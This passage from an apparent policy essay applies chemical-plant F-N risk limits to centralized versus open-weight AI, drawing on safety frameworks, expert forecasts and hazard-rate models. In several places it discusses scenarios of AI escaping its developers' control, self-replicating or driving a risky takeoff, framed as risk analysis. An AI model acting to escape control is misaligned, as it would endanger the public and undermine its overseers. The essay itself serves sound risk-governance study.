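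Centralized AI has the opposite problem, because it remains a single unit while the number of people who depend on it grows. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix describe how a chemical plant in Toulouse moved away from the expanding city four times between 1675 and the First World War. It then stayed in place while the population of the urban area grew tenfold and houses were built closer to it. A disaster occurred at the site, the AZF plant, in 2001. Each new street had added only a little risk, and people making decisions case by case never considered the total. A hosted model that gains one hospital or bank at a time could become a million-death hazard in the same way, without any change to the model.

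One remedy is to treat a limit as a "bucket of risk", British regulators' term for a total that each newcomer adds to until it is full. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix apply the idea to a single plant, where each new building nearby uses up part of the plant's limit. They warn that a first-come, first-served rule could set off a rush and reward less desirable projects for being early. If a government set such a limit for AI as a whole, the first few developers might use all of it. Later ones would then have to stay out, so the rule would centralize AI even though it was neutral on centralization.

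Adding up scores would remove the inconsistency that Evans and Høj demonstrate by pooling two plants, but choosing the unit carefully would not. Even with added scores, the regulator would still have to know which failures happen together.

### Which disagreements are about values?

Most of the disagreements in this comparison concern facts that nobody knows well, and only a few concern how bad a given outcome would be:

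| Disagreement | What it turns on | Effect in the illustrations |
|---|---|---|
| Are deaths worse in themselves when they happen together? | Values | Centralized AI scores from 0.16 to 100,000 times as much as diffuse AI |
| How much further harm would a million deaths do? | Facts about survivors and institutions | Further harm equal to 2.2 million deaths supports an exponent of 1.1 |
| How likely is a catastrophe from diffuse AI? | Probabilities | With strong aversion, diffuse AI loses above 1 in 10,000 a year |
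| How large could that catastrophe be? | Probabilities | The threshold falls to 1 in a million if it kills ten million and γ is 2 |
| Should doubt about the odds count against an arrangement? | Values | Being 90% sure of safety can score the same as a known risk |
| Do separate systems fail together? | Probabilities | E + 3σ rises from 3,100 to 10,000 |
| Are smaller operators less reliable? | Probabilities | Independent parts lose if they fail more than about 63 times as often |
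| What counts as one installation? | Mostly probabilities, partly convention | Permitted deaths rise up to 10,000-fold |

People don't always know which kind of disagreement they are having. Rheinberger and Treich report Sunstein's argument that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters, because the public overestimates the chance of whatever it dreads and politicians go along. They also report his worry, expressed elsewhere, that people neglect such disasters. Each can be true of some hazards. Neither mistake is a view about how bad a disaster would be, and better estimates could correct either one.

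The choice of exponent also matters less than it appears from the first table. When diffuse AI has no tail, regulators with exponents of 1.4 and 2 differ by a factor of 1,000 over how much worse centralized AI is. When diffuse AI can also cause a million-death event, they disagree about which arrangement to choose only if the annual chance of that event is between 1 in 10,100 and 1 in 10,000. For a ten-million-death event, the range is wider, from 1 in a million to 1 in 250,000. A scale-neutral regulator would disagree with both far more often, and would choose centralized AI if diffuse AI had any tail at all.

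## Can an F-N limit be set for AI catastrophes?

Even after settling every question about values, a regulator would still need a rule for AI developers to follow. Most existing AI rules name a dangerous capability or a size of disaster. No government appears to have set an F-N line for AI, which would limit how often AI may cause accidents of each size. A government could use a line from the chemical industry, but centralized and diffuse AI would probably both exceed it by so much that it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

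### What AI rules contain now

Developers mostly set capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as help someone develop a biological weapon or replicate without human help. Every company policy in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) uses these thresholds.

Capabilities are easier to test than risks, because a risk also depends on who gets the model and how well everyone else is prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes capability thresholds for showing that harm is possible but not how likely it is. These thresholds also can't distinguish centralized from diffuse AI, because a model can do the same things whether one company hosts it or a million people download it.

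The safeguards attached to the thresholds do distinguish between centralized and diffuse AI. According to METR, the policies require developers to protect a model's weights from theft as the model approaches a threshold. No company can do that while offering the weights for download. The policies therefore favor central control of the most dangerous models, although nobody has compared the accidents that each arrangement would cause.

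*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No company had stated the risk it would accept as a severity combined with a probability. Three companies, xAI, OpenAI and Magic, gave some figures for severity but did not say how likely such an event would have to be before it became unacceptable. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

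Laws don't set an F-N limit either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, but lets them describe risks in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) but sets no tolerable frequency. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, October 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted governments to shut down a model only if it was poised to kill more than 50 people.

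Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that laws and international commitments call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, although Britain has had a numerical risk threshold for chemical sites since 2001.

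A rule that sets a size threshold but no frequency can still be severely scale averse. Suppose a rule covers only incidents that kill more than 50 people. Ten thousand accidents a year that kill ten people each would cause 100,000 deaths without triggering it, while one accident with 51 deaths would trigger it. The rule would also treat 51 deaths the same as a billion. Other laws, such as those on negligence and product safety, may deal with the smaller accidents, so the threshold may only determine which regulator handles which accidents. But if those laws are weak, diffuse AI could cause far more deaths than centralized AI without ever coming under the rule.

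### Proposals for numerical limits

In other dangerous industries, the government usually decides how much risk is acceptable, according to a comparison of nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). US aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to one per billion flight-hours.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for similar limits on AI. One of their examples is a rule that would prohibit an AI system from adding more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They think such thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because risk estimates are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set their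 capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues also include an F-N diagram, with limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. They don't add an aversion factor, but anyone who borrowed one of those limits might adopt one through its slope. Two lines that start at the same frequency at one death, with slopes of 1 and 2, differ by a factor of 1,000 at 1,000 deaths.

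Other proposals don't appear to include scale aversion either. The tolerance that Siméon Campos and colleagues propose in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is neutral if it measures severity in deaths. Deepika Raman and colleagues (2025) propose thresholds for a wider set of harms, including deception, discrimination and socioeconomic damage. Which harms to count is a separate question from whether one large harm is worse than many small ones.

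The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) favors tiers of risk, which it describes as a way to help developers, regulators and the public discuss what is acceptable. Tiers can include scale aversion without an F-N line, as France's grid for industrial accidents did.

### Chemical-plant lines at eight billion deaths

The Dutch line, 0.001/N², was meant for chemical plants. Extended to the whole human population of about 8.2 billion, it allows extinction with a frequency of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year. A British line, drawn with a slope of 1 through HSE's point for 50 deaths, allows about 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 820 billion years, which is about 60 times the age of the universe. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If such an impact killed everyone, this natural risk alone would be about 8,000 times the British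 limit.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are much higher than that. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts answered questions in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Treating the risk as constant until 2050 turns these into yearly chances:

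| Event | Experts' forecast per year | British line (slope 1) | Dutch line (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths (or $100 billion in damage) | 1 in 25 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| At least 820 million deaths, slow progress | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 7 × 10²⁰ |
| At least 820 million deaths, rapid progress | 1 in 480 | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 7 × 10²⁰ |

The experts' forecasts put the risk from AI worldwide at about that of 200 British chemical sites that each just meet the limit at 50 deaths, and at that of 34 million such sites at 820 million deaths, even with slow AI progress. The gap widens because the forecast frequency falls with a slope of only about 0.2 to 0.3 as the number of deaths rises, far less steeply than a risk-neutral line.

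The forecasts compare slow with rapid progress, not centralized with diffuse AI. But suppose the two arrangements differed by as much, with a risk of 1 in 2,400 for one and 1 in 480 for the other. The first would exceed the British limit by a factor of 34 million and the second by a factor of 170 million. Both would fail, so a regulator couldn't tell from the verdict alone which was safer. Even if a government gave AI the combined allowance of a million just-tolerable chemical sites, the safer arrangement would still exceed it by a factor of 34. Hong Kong's guidelines would reject both arrangements whatever their probability of catastrophe, because they rule out anything that could kill more than 1,000 people.

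A more lenient line for AI alone would allow too many ordinary accidents. To pass the slow-progress forecast, a line with a slope of 1 would need a base point of about 340,000. That would allow 340,000 fatal AI accidents a year, of which about 6,700 could kill 50 people or more. No single straight line on the graph can be strict enough for ordinary accidents and still allow the largest forecast catastrophes.

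The regulator could compare how far each arrangement exceeds the limit instead of requiring them to meet it. It could use the largest ratio of frequency to limit, which Evans and Høj call the intolerability measure. If that ratio occurs at extinction for both arrangements, the limit is the same for both and cancels out. The measure then ranks them by their chance of causing extinction, which the regulator could have done without an F-N limit.

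Multiplying severity by probability has a similar problem if extinction counts as infinitely bad. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that with even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment would appear to be infinite. A one in a billion chance would then score the same as a one in two chance. Counting only deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive today keeps the severity finite, but it leaves out everyone who might have lived later.

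A regulator could instead drop the limit and keep HSE's other requirement, that operators reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator would then compare arrangements by how much they reduce risk relative to their expense and the benefits forgone. AIGI also wants risk managers to consider benefits, once they understand the potential harms. This requirement seems the most useful idea to take from chemical safety, although relying on it alone gives up the limit that HSE thought necessary for the worst consequences.

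Some developers already judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that when the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may pass this test while the total risk from diffuse AI grows large.

### Probabilities without a record

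All of these comparisons take the forecasts at face value. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that probabilities of AI catastrophe have a sound basis. They argue that a probability needs either a useful record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, they argue, so the forecasts are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

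The objection weakens a ranking of centralized and diffuse AI more than it weakens a finding that AI exceeds the limit. If the slow-progress forecast were a million times too high, the corrected figure would still be 34 times the British limit at 820 million deaths. But the ranking could change if one estimate was off by a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a number with no basis can't show that AI exceeds the limit either. However, operators of dangerous plants normally have to show that their risk is low enough, and an AI developer couldn't do that without a probability.

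Expert panels offer a partial answer, because they at least show how much informed people disagree. Experts put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) at 70%, and the general public at 35%. The agreement between experts and superforecasters is mildly reassuring, but both groups may rely on the same public arguments, and nobody can check how well they predict events that have never happened.

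Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of records in the 1970s. The US reactor safety study of 1975 broke a large accident down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a loss of power, and estimated the probability of each. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the study but think its method doesn't transfer directly to language models. The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system can fail, whereas these models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. An adaptation of the method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues gives risk bands instead of exact probabilities and documents the assumptions behind them.

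The method suits attacks with known steps better than it suits an AI that escapes human control. If an attack has five steps, each with a one in ten chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds 1 time in 100,000. If AI doubles the chance at each step, the attack becomes 32 times as likely to succeed. Researchers can test how much AI helps with a single step, and the results could inform an estimate for diffuse AI, where anyone may attempt the attack. They are much less useful for estimating the chance that a central developer loses control of its own system, which might happen in a way that nobody had listed.

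Insurers also price disasters that haven't happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would be a good way to estimate how much a given disaster would cost, which is the horizontal axis of the graph, but the vertical axis would still require an estimate of how often such a disaster would happen.

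A strict numerical limit might even make the estimates worse. The safety forum post *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* warns against regulation that requires fake low probabilities backed by clever experiments, and against AI companies arguing that the chance of doom is 1 in 10 billion. For extinction in any one year, the British line would require a probability about 80 times lower than that. No amount of testing could confirm such a low probability, so the developer with the most inventive analysts would be the most likely to pass.

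Some methods avoid relying on a single probability. In robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably in most. A government could compare centralized and diffuse AI across futures in which biological attacks are easy or hard, and in which developers control their models well or badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* considers such techniques largely untested for frontier AI. People could still disagree about which futures are plausible enough to include.

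### An accident that can happen only once

Even a reliable probability of extinction would not fit an F-N curve well. A yearly frequency describes accidents that can recur, and averaging deaths over many years makes sense because people survive each accident and remain exposed to the next. Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Under the F-N method, this amounts to 820,000 expected deaths a year. Over 100,000 years that adds up to 82 billion deaths, ten times today's population, even though extinction can happen only once.

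A hazard rate describes the risk of an AI catastrophe better. It is the chance of catastrophe per month or year if none has happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard is 1% a month. After a year the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11%, because a catastrophe in March rules out another in April.

The hazard may also be high for a short time and then fall. Gan models a "takeoff" in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, though these figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates. In the model, the danger ends when the takeoff does. The hazard is about 0.92 a year if spread evenly over the 18 months but about 0.014 if spread over a century, so the choice of period alone changes the rate by a factor of 67.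 Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the rate exceeds 4 a year, which would mean more than four catastrophes a year if plotted as a frequency on an F-N graph.

A limit for the whole transition would make more sense than a yearly one. Freitas Groff (2023) similarly separates risks that suit a yearly rate, such as an asteroid strike, from risks tied to a single event, such as the creation of a particular kind of AI. A yearly limit could also reward a developer for spreading the same total risk over more years. Taking longer may well be worthwhile, but the justification should be a lower total risk. In Gan's scenario, total risk falls from 75% to about 4% when a common rule stretches the takeoff to 69 months, because safety research has more time to catch up.

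A limit on the total would also reflect how the number of developers affects their speed. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one more eager to race, and the total risk rises in the cases Gan calculates, which favors centralization. But if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges. The model also leaves out people who download an AI to build a weapon, since it concerns only AI that escapes its developers' control.

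F-N curves also understate the finality of extinction. If a disaster killed 8.1 billion people, the 100 million survivors might rebuild, but killing all 8.2 billion would rule out any recovery. On the Dutch line, extinction counts as only about 2.5% worse. A steeper slope would hardly help, because the two death tolls are nearly the same and the curve doesn't count what happens afterwards.

One response is a separate criterion for irreversible losses. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks outright instead of managing them. A ban on every action with any chance of causing extinction would prohibit too much, since almost any policy on AI might have some tiny chance of it. The treaties are a better model because they ban particular weapons, which inspectors can look for more easily than a probability.

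For AI, the equivalent might be a ban on releasing the weights of models above some threshold. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among its ten gaps. Such a ban would restrict diffuse AI. A good argument for it is that a government can release a centrally held model later but can't take back one it has already released. This assumes that whoever controls the model will still be willing to give up control later.

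### Harms that kill nobody

Centralized AI could lead to lasting authoritarian rule. A developer or government with the only powerful AI might use it to watch citizens, replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and stay in power indefinitely. If nobody died, this outcome would not appear on an F-N curve. Forethought's essay on a single Western AGI project gives the concentration of power as one of the main reasons against having one. Leaving this risk out biases the comparison toward centralized AI, perhaps by more than any choice of slope.

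Experts consider some loss of democracy much more likely than mass death. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The same experts gave a 5% chance that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. The loss of democracy would be less bad, and countries have recovered from dictatorship before. Diffuse AI wouldn't prevent that loss, though. Some forecasters expected AI to strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, and a government can use an open-weight model for those as easily as anyone else.

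The size of the regime also matters here. If ten authoritarian states each ruled a tenth of humanity, people would have somewhere to flee to and rival states might help to overthrow a regime, but neither would be possible if a single state ruled everyone. So even someone who weights all deaths equally could be averse to scale in political power. This may be the best argument that a scale-averse person has for diffuse AI, but it does not depend on F-N curves.

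Severity scales could put such harms on the same graph as deaths. If a regime ruled all 8.2 billion people for a century and made each year of life 1% worse, the loss would be 8.2 billion years of life, or about 100 million lives of 80 years each. If it made each year 10% worse, the loss would be about a billion lives. Either figure would fall by a factor of ten if the regime lasted only ten years. These losses can be plotted, but the percentage is a judgment about the value of freedom, and the duration is close to guesswork.

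Existing thresholds imply exchange rates between deaths and money, and the rates differ widely. If the death toll and the dollar loss in each definition are equally severe, xAI's threshold equates one death with $10 million, close to the US Environmental Protection Agency's $8 million. California's law implies $20 million, and the event in the expert survey implies $2 billion. The two may not have been meant as equal. Still, a 200-fold spread for something as familiar as money suggests that it would be hard to agree on how to weigh political freedom.

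The alternative is to set separate limits for deaths, financial losses and effects on political power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that it is unclear how to combine such different risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable. If diffuse AI failed the limit for deaths and centralized AI failed the one for political power, the regulator would have to decide which failure was worse without guidance from either limit.
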